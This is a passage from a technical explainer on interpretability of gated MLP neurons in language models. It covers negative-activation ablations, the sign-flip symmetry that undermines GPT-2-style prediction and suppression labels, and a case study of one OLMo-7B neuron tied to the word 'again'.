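| Qwen | BLiMP | 82.5 | 80.6 | 81.3 | 82.4 |
| Qwen | TSE | 84.8 | 78.6 | 82.4 | 84.7 |
| Qwen | eight others | 74.9 | 72.9 | 73.2 | 74.8 |

In Llama and Mistral, the intervention on 1% of neurons brought TSE accuracy close to guessing, while the matched control slightly improved it. The control generally did more harm on the other eight benchmarks. In Llama, accuracy on easy science questions (ARC Easy) fell from 81.1% to 76.2% with the Wasserstein neurons and to 60.4% with the control. The only exception among the eight in Llama was TruthfulQA, where the score fell from 45.2% to 39.8% with the Wasserstein neurons and to 42.9% with the control.

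The case for a special link with grammar is weaker than the TSE figures alone suggest. On BLiMP, the broader test, the losses were only 3.7 points in Llama and 5.4 in Mistral. In Qwen, intervening on the Wasserstein neurons hurt grammar more than intervening on the control neurons did, but the two interventions did about equal harm on the other benchmarks.

The control results also suggest that the negative side matters in ordinary neurons. Removing it from the 40% of Llama's neurons with the least unusual distributions lowered scores on the non-grammatical benchmarks by more than ten points. Any 1% of these neurons may be dispensable, but their small contributions add up.

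One weakness of the method is that setting values to zero also changes a neuron's average output, which later layers may depend on. Replacing the negative-side outputs with their average instead would show how much of the harm comes from losing information that varies with the text.

### Where the damage occurs

In Llama, the intervention caused more prediction errors than the matched control on determiners such as "the", auxiliary verbs, particles and punctuation, but not on nouns, main verbs, adjectives or adverbs. Kong and colleagues also divided Llama's layers into eight groups of four and intervened on one group at a time. The effect was largest in the early groups. Intervening on the first four layers alone increased errors on words like "ever" by 20%.

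A neuron in Pythia 1.4B shows how the negative side can separate similar inputs. Kong and colleagues formed 1,000 random pairs of tokens from WikiText-2 and picked the ten, including "for" and "the", that the neuron separated most relative to how similar the inputs were. In eight of the ten, both pre-activations were negative, but one was much further below zero than the other. GELU preserves part of such a difference. It turns −0.7 into about −0.17 and −4 into about −0.0001, whereas ReLU would turn both into zero.

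Pairs with two negative values were common in Pythia's early layers. In Llama, most of the strongly separated pairs had one positive and one negative value, but pairs with two negative values were again more common in early layers. Llama layers with more pairs of two negative values also lost more grammatical accuracy under the intervention. Kong and colleagues call this evidence suggestive rather than causal, because zeroing negative values erases the difference within exactly those pairs.

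The damage also grows during training. Across successive saved versions of Pythia 1.4B, intervening on the same 5% of neurons caused more grammatical errors the further the neurons' distributions moved from a bell curve. The two control groups showed little or no such trend.

### Reversing the sign instead of removing it

Kong and colleagues also tested the sign more directly by making each negative output of Swish positive while keeping its size. The gate factor in a gated neuron is then never negative, so the activation always has the same sign as the linear input value. This removes the sign reversal that a negative gate value causes without changing the activation's size. When they changed the top 2% of Wasserstein neurons in this way, perplexity rose from 6.50 to 2,277.

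That was worse than zeroing the same neurons' positive gate values, which was worse than zeroing the negative ones. Replacing Swish with ReLU only on the positive side, where the two functions are similar, made very little difference.

The sign of these neurons' outputs clearly matters, but changing an output from −0.27 to +0.27 also moves it twice as far as changing it to 0. Tripling it to −0.81 would move it as far as flipping the sign does, but none of the four modifications in the paper does this. Some of the difference between a doubled perplexity and one of 2,277 may therefore come from the larger change.

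### Why a negative gate value does not settle the direction

These experiments show that trained models use the negative outputs of GELU and Swish. How a negative output affects a token's score depends on whether the neuron has a gate.

In Pythia, a negative pre-activation always gives a negative activation, so the output weights are enough to tell which scores the neuron then raises or lowers. In Llama, whether the neuron raises or lowers a score also depends on the linear input value. With a gate value of −1, the example neuron lowers the score of "cat" by 1.1 if the linear input value is 2 and raises it by 1.1 if that value is −2.

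Kong and colleagues used only the gate value to select neurons and change their outputs. Zeroing a negative gate value in Llama removes both positive and negative activations, so the accuracy figures combine the two. Many of the affected neurons are also in early layers, where they influence grammar largely through how later layers use their output, and their direct effect on token scores may be a small part of that influence. An experiment could separate the two cases by zeroing negative gate values only where the linear input value is positive, and then only where it is negative.

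## Role labels from GPT-2 and which of them survive

Interpretability researchers often label a neuron by its role, such as "predicts years". In 2024, Gurnee and colleagues defined five such labels for GPT-2 neurons based on their output weights. A gated neuron can either promote or suppress a token with the same output weights, so a label that specifies one or the other needs more evidence in a gated model than it did in GPT-2. A simple symmetry of gated neurons can be used to identify the labels this affects.

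### Five labels and the numbers behind them

The labels "prediction", "suppression" and "partition" depend on how a neuron's output weights line up with the vocabulary. For each token, Gurnee and colleagues computed the cosine similarity between the output weights and the token's unembedding vector. This is their dot product divided by the lengths of both vectors, so it lies between −1 and 1. A GPT-2 neuron therefore has 50,257 cosines. If c is the cosine for one token, m is the average of all the cosines and σ is their standard deviation, then

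variance = average of (c − m)²

skew = average of (c − m)³ / σ³

kurtosis = average of (c − m)⁴ / σ⁴

Variance measures how widely the cosines spread. Kurtosis is high when a few tokens lie very far from the rest, and skew shows which side they are on.

A prediction neuron has high kurtosis and positive skew. It raises the scores of a small set of related tokens and leaves most others almost unchanged. One example in GPT-2 medium raises the scores of the numbers from 1700 to 2050, which usually stand for years. A suppression neuron has high kurtosis and negative skew. One example lowers the scores of tokens containing an opening parenthesis. A partition neuron has high variance. It splits the vocabulary into two large groups, such as tokens that begin with a space and tokens that don't, and raises the scores of one group while lowering those of the other.

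Suppose a vocabulary has 10,000 tokens, and a neuron's output weights have the same positive cosine with 20 of them and a cosine of zero with the rest. The skew of the cosines is then about 22 and their kurtosis about 498, compared with 0 and 3 for a bell curve. If the 20 cosines are negative instead, the skew is about −22 and the kurtosis is still about 498.

Entropy neurons change how confident the model is without favouring particular tokens. Entropy is high when a prediction spreads evenly over many tokens and low when it concentrates on one. Gurnee and colleagues found these neurons while looking at unusually large weights. Training penalises large weights, so a neuron that keeps them is probably useful. One neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 medium had some of the largest weights in the model, yet its effect on the scores varied less from token to token than any other neuron's.

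Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, used a singular value decomposition of the unembedding matrix to find where such weights point. The decomposition lists perpendicular directions in the residual stream by how strongly the matrix scales them. In GPT-2 small, the scaling drops almost to zero for roughly the last dozen of the 768 directions. Stolfo and colleagues call the span of these directions an effective null space, and entropy neurons write almost entirely into it. The statistic for the label is the null-space share, which is the length of the part of the output weights that lies in this space, divided by their full length.

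The fifth label concerns attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer. A head distributes a total attention of 1 over the tokens so far, and heads often put nearly all of it on the marker at the start of the text. The head then adds very little, because what it copies from the marker is small (for the median head in GPT-2 medium, 19.4 times smaller than the average for other tokens). A neuron can therefore effectively switch a head off by writing a vector that draws the head's attention to the marker. Gurnee and colleagues scored each neuron-head pair by the dot product of the neuron's output weights and the direction that attracts the head to the marker. A positive score makes the neuron an attention deactivation neuron, and a negative score makes it an attention activation neuron.

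They checked one high-scoring pair by removing the neuron's contribution from the head's input. After the removal, the head paid less attention to the marker and its output grew wherever the neuron's activation had been positive, as the label implies.

### Prediction first, suppression last

In all five copies of GPT-2 medium that Gurnee and colleagues examined, prediction neurons become steadily more common from about the middle layer onwards. At the very end, suppression neurons suddenly outnumber them. This pattern could have been an artifact of GPT-2 using the same matrix to read tokens in and to score them, so Gurnee and colleagues repeated the analysis on five Pythia models with between 410 million and 6.9 billion parameters and got largely the same results.

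Suppression neurons were also active far more often when the next token belonged to the set they suppress. For example, a neuron that lowers the scores of years was often active just before a year. Gurnee and colleagues suggested that these neurons respond when a year is plausible but uncertain. GPT-2 has many neurons that raise the scores of years and many that lower them, and if their errors are somewhat independent, combining them could give a better estimate than any one neuron. On this view, the middle and later layers raise the scores of candidate tokens, and the last layers moderate those increases.

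This account assumes that an active neuron has a positive activation, as strongly active GELU neurons nearly always do. When a SwiGLU neuron with positive skew has a strongly negative activation, it suppresses the tokens it is labeled as predicting.

### A flip that leaves a gated neuron unchanged

For gated neurons, the trouble with "prediction" and "suppression" starts before anyone runs the model. Take a gated neuron with gate value g, linear input value v and output weights w. Reverse the sign of every linear input weight and every output weight, and leave the gate weights alone. For any residual stream vector, the following then holds:

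1. The gate value is still g, because the gate weights have not changed.
2. The linear input value is now −v, because it is a dot product with the reversed weights.
3. The activation is now Swish(g) × (−v), which is −a if the old activation was a.
4. The neuron adds (−a) × (−w) to the residual stream, which equals a × w, exactly what it added before.

So the flipped neuron contributes the same vector as the original on every text. The proof uses no property of Swish, so it also applies to GEGLU, ReGLU, the original GLU and bilinear layers. If the linear input has a bias, its sign must change too.

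*Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) explains that multiplying a SwiGLU neuron's linear input weights by any nonzero number and dividing its output weights by the same number leaves the layer's output unchanged. The flip is the case where that number is −1.

In gpt-oss, the code adds 1 to the linear input value, so flipping a neuron with linear input bias b also requires changing that bias to −b − 2. The two versions then agree as long as their linear input values stay within the limits set by the code. Beyond those limits they differ, because the limits are symmetric around 0 rather than −1.

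Before the flip, the "cat" and "dog" neuron had linear input weights (0, 0, 2) and output weights (1, 0, −2). In the first context, its activation of about 5.7 raised "cat" by 11.4. The flip changes the weights to (0, 0, −2) and (−1, 0, 2). In the same context, the activation is now about −5.7 and the dot product with "cat" is −2, so the neuron still raises "cat" by 11.4. But vocabulary projection now ranks "dog" first and "cat" last. A researcher who labelled the neuron from that ranking would reverse the label, although the neuron does the same thing as before.

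Gerstner and Schütze described a neuron in the last layer of OLMo-7B, an open SwiGLU model, whose output weights point away from the word "again". In their *GLUScope* paper a year later, the same neuron's output weights point towards "again". The linear input weights changed sign as well, so both descriptions are correct.

### Training picks the version by chance

Training does not favor either version. The usual random starting weights are as likely to be positive as negative, so a neuron is equally likely to start as either one. Gradients then determine how training adjusts each weight. *Same Function, Different Gradients* shows that rescaling a neuron changes the gradients of its linear input weights and its output weights by inverse factors. When the scaling number is −1, these gradients only change sign. Standard training methods respond to a reversed gradient with a reversed adjustment,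 so the two versions remain mirror images to the end of training.

Positive and negative skew should therefore be about equally common in every layer of a gated model, whatever its neurons do. In GPT-2, positive skew becomes common in later layers and negative skew is more common in the last ones. This pattern could not appear in a count of skews in gated models, even if they promoted and suppressed tokens in the same order as GPT-2.

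Sweeney (2026) notes in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* that an entry of one model's residual stream can correspond to the negative of a differently numbered entry in another model that computes the same function. Copying an intervention between the two models without accounting for the sign change would then push in the wrong direction. Sweeney calls the question "which neuron is this?" ill-posed until one has fixed the numbering and signs, and proposes checking claims about individual entries against changes that leave the model's behaviour intact. By the same test, a role label that changes under the flip cannot be a property of what a gated neuron computes.

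### Why the flip fails for GELU

GPT-2's labels do not have this problem, because the corresponding flip changes what a GPT-2 neuron does. A neuron without a gate has only one set of input weights, so the flip reverses the signs of those weights, the bias and the output weights. According to *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026), this preserves the neuron's effect if its activation function is odd (f(−z) = −f(z) for every input z). The hyperbolic tangent, common in older neural networks, is odd, but GPT-2 uses GELU, which is not.

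To see what goes wrong, write z for the pre-activation. The flip turns it into −z. GELU multiplies its input by Φ, and Φ(−z) = 1 − Φ(z) because the bell curve is symmetric. Therefore

GELU(−z) = −z × (1 − Φ(z)) = GELU(z) − z.

The flipped neuron multiplies this by −w, so it adds (z − GELU(z)) × w to the residual stream, whereas the original adds GELU(z) × w. The two are equal only when z is 0.

| Pre-activation of the original neuron | Original adds | Flipped neuron adds |
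|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.996 × w | 0.004 × w |
| 1 | 0.84 × w | 0.16 × w |
| −1 | −0.16 × w | −0.84 × w |
| −3 | −0.004 × w | −2.996 × w |

The flipped neuron does almost nothing when the original pushes strongly in the direction of w, and it pushes strongly against w when the original is nearly inactive. A researcher could tell the two apart from a single text, so the sign of the skew is informative in GPT-2 and in recent ungated models such as Nemotron 3 Nano.

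### Which statistics survive the flip

Flipping a gated neuron replaces its output weights w with −w, which reverses the sign of every cosine c with the vocabulary. The mean cosine m also changes sign, and so does each difference c − m. Variance and kurtosis stay the same because they raise that difference to an even power, but skew cubes it and changes sign. The null-space share is a ratio of two lengths, so it stays the same. The attention score is a dot product with w, so it changes sign.

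| Label in GPT-2 | Statistic | After the flip | What the weights still show in a gated model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction or suppression | kurtosis | same | the neuron writes sharply to a few tokens |
| Prediction or suppression | skew | reversed | nothing about direction |
| Partition | variance | same | the neuron moves two large groups of tokens in opposite directions |
| Entropy | null-space share | same | the neuron writes where the unembedding hardly responds |
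| Attention activation or deactivation | attention score | reversed, same size | the neuron affects whether the head attends to the first marker |

In a gated model, prediction and suppression neurons therefore merge into one group of neurons whose output concentrates on a few tokens. Kurtosis still identifies these neurons, and vocabulary projection still lists the tokens, but only recorded activations can show whether a neuron raises or lowers the tokens' scores. Partition neurons keep their label because it means only that a neuron raises the scores of one group of tokens and lowers those of another.

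The size of an attention neuron's score still shows how strongly the neuron can influence the head. A gated neuron with a high score switches the head off when the neuron's activation is positive and can switch it back on when the activation is negative. GPT-2 would need two neurons with opposite output weights to produce strong effects in both directions.

Stolfo and colleagues added the label "token frequency neuron", which divides in the same way. Such a neuron raises or lowers each token's score in proportion to the logarithm of how often the token occurs. The share of its effect that follows this pattern has no sign, so it survives the flip, but whether the output weights favour common or rare words does not survive.

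The length of the output weights is also less informative than in GPT-2. Multiplying a gated neuron's linear input weights by 10 and dividing its output weights by 10 does not change its contribution, so a neuron with short output weights can still make large contributions. Cosines and the null-space share are unaffected because they do not depend on length, but a search for entropy neurons that starts from long output weights would need to account for the linear input weights.

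### Entropy neurons as a partial exception

An entropy neuron has almost no direct effect on any token's score, because w · u is close to zero for the whole vocabulary. Reversing the sign of its activation leaves the direct effect close to zero, so to that extent the label holds for a gated neuron.

The neuron changes the model's confidence through s, the divisor in the final normalisation. A longer residual stream means a larger s and a less certain prediction, and a shorter one has the opposite effect. If r is the residual stream without the neuron's contribution, the squared length with it is

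‖r + a × w‖² = ‖r‖² + 2a × (r · w) + a² × ‖w‖².

The last term always adds length. The middle term adds length if a and r · w have the same sign and removes it if they have opposite signs. Suppose the stream has a length of 10 along the direction of w and 20 at right angles to it, for a total length of 22.4. Adding 5 in the direction of w brings the total to 25, and adding 5 in the opposite direction brings it to 20.6. If, without the neuron, the top token is 7.4 times as likely as the runner-up, this ratio falls to 6.0 in the first case and rises to 8.8 in the second.

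So the sign of the activation determines whether the neuron lowers or raises confidence, provided that the stream already has some component along w. If r · w is close to zero, or if the neuron's contribution is very large, an activation of either sign lengthens the stream and lowers confidence.

GPT-2 medium appears to divide this work between two neurons. When Gurnee and colleagues fixed the activation of the last-layer entropy neuron at higher and higher values, s rose sharply and so did the entropy of the prediction, but the correct token's rank hardly changed. A neuron in the previous layer has output weights pointing nearly the opposite way (cosine −0.886), and raising its activation lowered the entropy. A single gated neuron could do both by changing the sign of its activation. Even in GPT-2, raising the first neuron's activation sometimes lowered the entropy, which the formula allows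 because r · w depends on the text.

Stolfo and colleagues showed that entropy neurons also exist in a gated model, Llama 2 7B. They replaced each last-layer neuron's activation with its average and measured how much the model's loss changed, then repeated the measurement with s held fixed. The difference between the two changes is the part of the effect that runs through the normalisation. For the strongest entropy neurons, this part was about 80% of the effect in Llama 2 and GPT-2 small, but only 30% to 40% in the Pythia models and Gemma 2B, so the mechanism varies in strength among both gated and ungated models.

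The flip does not change this result. Replacing an activation with its average changes the residual stream by w multiplied by the difference between the average and the activation. The flip reverses the sign of both w and this difference, so their product stays the same.

A second experiment on Llama 2 depends on the sign. Stolfo and colleagues took the model's strongest entropy neuron and reset its activation to the average wherever it was higher. The model became more confident, and its loss rose where its prediction had been wrong and fell where it had been right. Above-average activations therefore make the model less confident, which limits the loss when its prediction is wrong.

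The experiment did not change below-average activations. In GPT-2 that would omit little, but in Llama 2 such activations can be strongly negative, and the strongly negative ones may well make the model more confident. If training had produced the flipped version of this neuron, the same procedure would have changed exactly the activations it now skips. The experiment therefore supports a claim about only one side of the neuron's range, which is not enough to call it a neuron that raises entropy.

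### Guessing the usual sign from the weights

In an appendix to their 2025 paper, Gerstner and Schütze try to keep the prediction and suppression labels without running the model. They multiply a neuron's skew by the cosine between its gate weights and its linear input weights. The neuron counts as a prediction neuron if the product is positive and a suppression neuron if it is negative. They treat the attention score the same way.

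The flip reverses the linear input weights, so it changes the sign of both this cosine and the skew, and their product stays the same. The repaired label therefore doesn't depend on which version of the neuron training produced, but it could still be wrong.

The repair assumes that the cosine indicates the usual sign of the activation. If the gate weights and linear input weights point in similar directions, a residual stream vector that opens the gate tends to make the linear input value positive, which gives a positive activation. If they point in opposite directions, a vector that opens the gate tends to make the linear input value negative, which gives a negative activation. Gerstner and Schütze call this indication "not very trustworthy", though they found the results interesting.

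If the gate value and the linear input value both followed bell curves centred on zero, with no preferred direction in the residual stream, a cosine of 0.5 would make the guess about the activation's sign correct in 67% of the cases where the gate is open. At a cosine of 0.1, it would be correct in 53%. The guess would work better for strong activations. If both values were two standard deviations from zero, the expected sign would be about 200 times as common as the other at a cosine of 0.5, but only 2.2 times as common at 0.1.

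In a trained model, the linear input value need not be centred on zero. If a neuron's linear input value is usually well below zero, its activations will be mostly negative when its gate is open, whatever the cosine. Many gated neurons also have cosines near zero. Some have no usual sign, such as a neuron in Gemma 3 4B whose values *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) plots. Most of its activations occur with an open gate, and positive and negative linear input values are equally common among them. Neither "prediction" nor "suppression" would describe such a neuron, and no statistic computed from its weights could justify choosing one over the other.

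### The counts for OLMo-7B

Gerstner and Schütze applied the repaired labels to all 352,256 MLP neurons in OLMo-7B:

| Label | Neurons |
|---|---|
| Prediction | 1,319 |
| Suppression | 410 |
| Partition | 1,000 |
| Entropy | 2 |
| Attention deactivation, with none of the labels above | 4 |
| No label | 349,521 |

More than 99% of the neurons have no label, partly because the thresholds are strict. Prediction and suppression neurons must have a kurtosis about 231 above that of a normal distribution. Gerstner and Schütze chose this value so that no partition neuron would also qualify. They set the variance threshold to give 1,000 partition neurons, so that count doesn't show how common such neurons are.

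The total of 1,729 prediction and suppression neurons comes from kurtosis alone, so it does not depend on the repair. The finding that these neurons are mostly in the final layers, as in GPT-2, does not depend on it either. But the split of the total into 1,319 and 410 depends entirely on the repair.

That three-to-one split is unlikely to be an accident, though. If the signs of the cosine and the skew were unrelated, about half of the neurons would fall into each group. Instead, when one picks the version of a neuron in which the gate weights and linear input weights agree, its output weights usually point towards the few tokens it affects most. This pattern in the weights fits the idea that most of these neurons promote tokens, but it does not show how any particular neuron behaves on text.

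Six neurons allow a rough check. Gerstner and Schütze picked them from the prediction and suppression group for close study and recorded their largest activations on 20 million tokens of OLMo's training text. In the table, the expected sign is the sign of the cosine.

| Main token | Cosine of gate and linear input weights | Expected sign | Largest positive activation | Largest negative activation |
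|---|---|---|---|---|
| "review" | 0.53 | positive | 13.75 | −2.25 |
| "well" | 0.48 | positive | 18.63 | −3.66 |
| "these" | 0.50 | positive | 12.79 | −2.18 |
| "when" | −0.45 | negative | 2.67 | −6.14 |
| "there" | −0.03 | negative | 14.41 | −2.31 |
| "again" | −0.72 | negative | 5.12 | −3.48 |

The largest activation has the expected sign in four of the six neurons. That is a modest success, since there are only six neurons, all from the last four layers, and they stood out for being easy to interpret. A neuron's largest activation also doesn't show which sign is more common among its activations.

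The neuron for "there" was the clearest suppression neuron that Gerstner and Schütze found in the model. Its output weights point towards "there", and the repair labels it a suppression neuron only because its cosine is slightly below zero. Yet its strongest activation by far is positive and comes after "here or", where it promotes "there". Gerstner and Schütze describe it as predicting that word. Requiring a minimum size for the cosine would have left this neuron unlabelled, but would not have helped with the neuron for "again", which has the largest cosine of the six and still has an open gate and the unexpected sign in 67.7% of its activations.

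## One neuron followed through four situations

Gerstner and Schütze examined how the neuron for "again" behaves under all four sign combinations. It is neuron 9634 in layer 31 of OLMo-7B-0424, written as 31.9634. Layers are numbered from zero, so this is the last of the model's 32 layers, and the neuron affects the token scores only directly.

### Three weight vectors along one line

The neuron's output weights and both sets of input weights lie along the direction of "again" and a few similar tokens. In absolute value, the cosine similarity is 0.72 between the gate and linear input weights, 0.72 between the gate and output weights, and 0.85 between the linear input weights and the output weights. Two random vectors in OLMo-7B's 4,096-dimensional residual stream typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.016, so training must have produced this alignment.

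The signs depend on which paper one reads, because Gerstner and Schütze describe the flipped version of the neuron in *GLUScope*:

| | 2025 paper | *GLUScope* |
|---|---|---|
| Output weights | away from "again" | towards "again" |
| Gate weights | away from "again" | away from "again" |
| Linear input weights | towards "again" | away from "again" |
| Cosine of gate and linear input weights | −0.72 | 0.72 |
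| Cosine of gate and output weights | 0.72 | −0.72 |
| Cosine of linear input and output weights | −0.85 | −0.85 |
| Largest positive activation | 5.12 | 3.48 |
| Largest negative activation | −3.48 | −5.12 |

The choice affects tools that show only the texts with a neuron's largest positive activations. With the 2025 version of the weights, such a tool would show texts in which this neuron lowers the score of "again", and with the *GLUScope* version, texts in which the neuron raises that score.

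From here on, all signs follow the *GLUScope* version, so a positive activation raises "again" and a negative one lowers it.

### Mostly negative, against expectation

In this version, both sets of input weights point away from "again". A residual stream vector that points towards "again" should therefore tend to make both the gate value and the linear input value negative, and one that points away should tend to make both positive. The activation is positive in either case, so Gerstner and Schütze expected mostly positive activations.

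They then ran the model on about 20 million tokens from 45,734 texts in Dolma, OLMo's training data, and counted how often each sign combination occurred. The table shows the results and the next tokens in the texts where each combination produced its strongest activations.

| Gate value | Linear input value | Share of tokens | Strongest activation | Typical next tokens | Effect on "again" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
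| positive | positive | about 15%, together with negative/positive | +3.48 | no clear pattern ("often", "body") | raises |
| positive | negative | 67.7% | −5.12 | "meanwhile", "instead", "later" | lowers |
| negative | positive | about 15%, together with positive/positive | at most 0.28 times the linear input value | no clear pattern | lowers |
| negative | negative | 17.34% | +1.58 | "again" | raises |

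The neuron lowers "again" at more than two thirds of all tokens. Its gate value is positive and its linear input value is negative at 67.7% of tokens. If residual stream vectors had no preferred direction, a cosine of 0.72 would give the two values the same sign about 75% of the time, and this combination would occur at only 12% of tokens.

The weights alone are not enough to predict this, because the imbalance comes from the vectors the neuron receives. The linear input value is negative at 85% of tokens, while the gate value is positive at 68% or more. OLMo's neurons have no biases that could shift these values, so the residual stream vectors must be unevenly spread around zero.

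This also means we can't take the match between the weights and "again" too literally. A negative linear input value should mean that the residual stream points towards "again", but "again" is not a likely next word at 85% of positions. For most tokens, the sign probably reflects a general offset and has little to do with the word.

The counts also give an activation of −0.01 the same weight as one of −5, so the 67.7% measures how often the neuron suppresses "again" but not how often the effect is large enough to matter. Gerstner has published the activation data for all of the model's neurons on Hugging Face, including average activations for each sign combination.

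### How the two inputs can disagree

For the neuron to lower "again", the gate value and the linear input value must have opposite signs, even though the two sets of input weights are similar. A small model of the neuron shows how this happens. Three vectors span at most three dimensions, so vectors with three entries can reproduce the neuron's cosines:

output weights = (1, 0, 0)

linear input weights = (−0.85, 0.52, 0)

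gate weights = (−0.72, 0.19, 0.66)

The real vectors have different lengths, which would change the size of the activations but not the geometry. The first entry of the residual stream now measures how far the stream points towards "again". The third entry affects only the gate value.

| Residual stream | Gate value | Linear input value | Activation | Effect on "again" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−2, 0, 0) | 1.44 | 1.70 | +2.0 | raises |
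| (2, 0, 4) | 1.20 | −1.70 | −1.6 | lowers |
| (−2, 0, −4) | −1.20 | 1.70 | −0.5 | lowers |
| (2, 0, 0) | −1.44 | −1.70 | +0.5 | raises |

Two of these vectors have a first entry of 2, so they point towards "again" equally strongly. When the third entry is 0, the neuron raises the score of "again" slightly. When it is 4, the gate value becomes positive and the neuron lowers the score by about three times that amount. The neuron's response to "again" therefore depends on another part of the residual stream, which affects the gate value but not the linear input.

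With a positive gate value, the neuron counteracts what the linear input weights detect. It lowers "again" if the residual stream points towards the word and raises it if the stream points away. With a slightly negative gate value, the neuron reinforces what those weights detect. *Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs* (Oh, Ahn and Yu, 2026) describes a related complication in studying whether a neuron's output counteracts or reinforces its input. If a gated neuron's gate is usually closed, the answer from its weights can differ from the answer on actual inputs.

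### Lowering "again" before "meanwhile"

The neuron's strongest activation, −5.12, occurs at the end of a sentence about an apartment building in Los Angeles, and the next sentence begins with "Meanwhile". Many other strong negative activations are also on punctuation, in texts that continue with "meanwhile" or "instead".

Gerstner and Schütze suggest that the neuron keeps the model from confusing these words with "again". All of them are adverbs that can open a sentence and relate it to an earlier one, so a residual stream vector that favours "meanwhile" may also point partly towards "again". The linear input value would then be negative. If the gate value is also positive, the neuron suppresses "again" in favour of the better candidates. In the small model, the vector (2, 0, 4) represents this case.

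This is plausible, but it covers only the strongest cases. The neuron suppresses "again" at 67.7% of tokens, and an adverb like "meanwhile" can be the next word at only a small fraction of them. The explanation also implies that "again" already ranks high among the predictions in these contexts before the last MLP layer. One could check this by applying the unembedding to the residual stream at that point and looking up the rank of "again". If it ranked low, lowering it further would achieve nothing, and the neuron's main effect might be something else, such as raising tokens at the opposite end of the neuron's token list.

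### Raising "again" after "once"

When both values are negative, the strongest activations are easy to interpret. The next token often is, or could be, "again". Many of these activations are on "once", as in "once again". Gerstner and Schütze report that "again" already ranks high before the neuron acts, but the model might still choose another token. They find that the neuron makes "again" more likely.

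These activations depend on Swish dipping below zero. If the gate used ReLU instead, the neuron would output zero in exactly the contexts where its output is most relevant.

The dip also keeps the activations small, never above 1.58 on the 20 million tokens. Because Swish never falls below −0.28, even an activation of 1.58 requires a linear input value of about −5.7 or lower. So the linear input weights must detect "again" strongly while the gate value stays close to zero.

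In the small model, the boost first grows and then fades as the residual stream points more strongly towards "again". The activation is 0.47 for the vector (2, 0, 0), 0.57 for (3, 0, 0) and only 0.05 for (10, 0, 0), where the gate value is −7.2 and Swish is almost zero. If the real neuron works the same way, it boosts "again" most when the word is a candidate but not yet certain. That would make sense, because a word that is already certain needs no boost, and it would fit the examples, in which "again" is already near the top.

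### Strong activations without a clear pattern

When both values are positive, the neuron also raises "again", and more strongly, but the texts where this happens have no apparent connection with the word. The largest activation, 3.48, is on "door" in a passage about doorjambs, where it is followed by "often". The next largest is on the last syllable of "volcanoes", followed by "body".

Gerstner and Schütze offer a hypothesis based on superposition, the idea that a model represents more concepts than its residual stream has dimensions. The directions for different concepts then can't all be perpendicular, so a vector can point away from "again" for reasons unrelated to the word. The neuron would correct this by adding some "again" back. But this hypothesis fits almost any text. A reader who finds no pattern in the examples can always attribute them to overlapping directions, so the lack of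 a pattern is weak support. A better test would be to identify which other concepts push the residual stream away from "again" in these texts.

Even if the hypothesis is right, these activations may hardly affect the model's predictions. Suppose an activation of 1 raises the score of "again" by 1. An activation of 3.48 then multiplies the word's softmax weight by about 32. If "again" had a probability of one in a million after "door", its probability would rise to about 32 in a million, which is still negligible. An activation of 1.58 multiplies the weight by only about 5, but if "again" had a probability of 20% after "once", its probability would rise to about 55%, a far larger change than the stronger activation produced.

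The remaining combination, a negative gate value with a positive linear input value, weakly lowers the score of "again". Gerstner and Schütze found no pattern there either. Given the geometry of the weights, the residual stream points away from "again" in these cases, so the neuron would mostly lower the score of an already unlikely word.

### How firm the readings are

Anyone with the model can repeat the measurements of the counts and the extreme activations. The interpretations are less certain because they come from reading examples. For each sign combination, *GLUScope* shows the 16 texts with the strongest activations. Both values are negative at around 3.5 million of the 20 million tokens, so the link with "once again" is based on a tiny and extreme sample. The next word can't be "again" at most of those 3.5 million tokens. The neuron's activation is usually weaker there, and its effect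 is unknown.

The neuron is also not typical, because Gerstner and Schütze chose one that was easy to interpret. They concede that their case studies can be "accused of cherry-picking" and that neurons in earlier layers may behave differently.

As of 2025, Gerstner and Schütze had not yet run ablations, which remove a neuron's contribution and measure what changes, but planned to in later work. An informative ablation for this neuron would set its activation to zero only where both values are negative, and compare the probability of "again" after "once" with and without this change. A large drop would show that the model relies on the neuron there. A small drop would mean that the prediction comes mostly from other neurons and attention heads, and that the "once again" pattern in this neuron's activations has little influence on the output. The same ablation before "meanwhile" would test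 whether the neuron prevents the model from wrongly predicting "again".

### Testing the role labels

The measurements are enough to test the labels, however the texts should be interpreted. The skew rule that Gurnee and colleagues devised for GPT-2 labels the 2025 version of the neuron "suppression" and the *GLUScope* version "prediction". The cosine repair labels both versions "prediction", because the skew and the cosine are both negative in the 2025 version and both positive in the *GLUScope* version.

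The activations do not support that label. When the gate value is positive, the linear input value is negative in at least 82% of cases, so the repair predicts the wrong sign at least four times out of five. For a neuron with such a large cosine, the repair should have been right about three times out of four.

| Criterion | Label |
|---|---|
| Skew, 2025 version of the weights | suppression |
| Skew, *GLUScope* version of the weights | prediction |
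| Cosine repair, either version | prediction |
| Most frequent sign of the activation | suppression |
| Sign of the largest activation | suppression |
| Sign when "again" is a likely next word | prediction |

Going by frequency or size, "suppression neuron" would be the right label for this neuron on most tokens, but it would be wrong in contexts where "again" is a plausible next word. Suppression neurons in GPT-2 are active far more often just before the tokens they suppress, whereas this neuron tends to promote "again" just before the word appears, at least in the examples that Gerstner and Schütze found.

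An ordinary list of top activations would not have shown this. The largest positive activations would include "door" and "volcanoes", and the largest negative ones would include sentences followed by "Meanwhile", but the activations on "once" are too small for either list. Gerstner and Schütze found them only because an early version of *GLUScope* sorted the examples by sign combination before ranking them.

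## Labels that compare what a neuron reads with what it writes

The neuron for "again" promotes the word in some texts and suppresses it in others, and its output weights point towards the word in one version and away from it in the other. But the cosine between its linear input weights and its output weights is −0.85 in both versions. Gerstner and Schütze use this cosine for a different kind of label, which describes what the neuron does to the direction that its linear input weights detect, rather than naming a token that the neuron promotes or suppresses.

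### A cosine that survives the flip

The sign flip reverses both the linear input weights i and the output weights w. Their dot product stays the same, because (−i) · (−w) = i · w, and their lengths don't change, so the cosine between them stays the same. The two cosines that involve the gate weights do change sign, so Gerstner and Schütze use only the absolute value of the cosine between the gate weights and the output weights.

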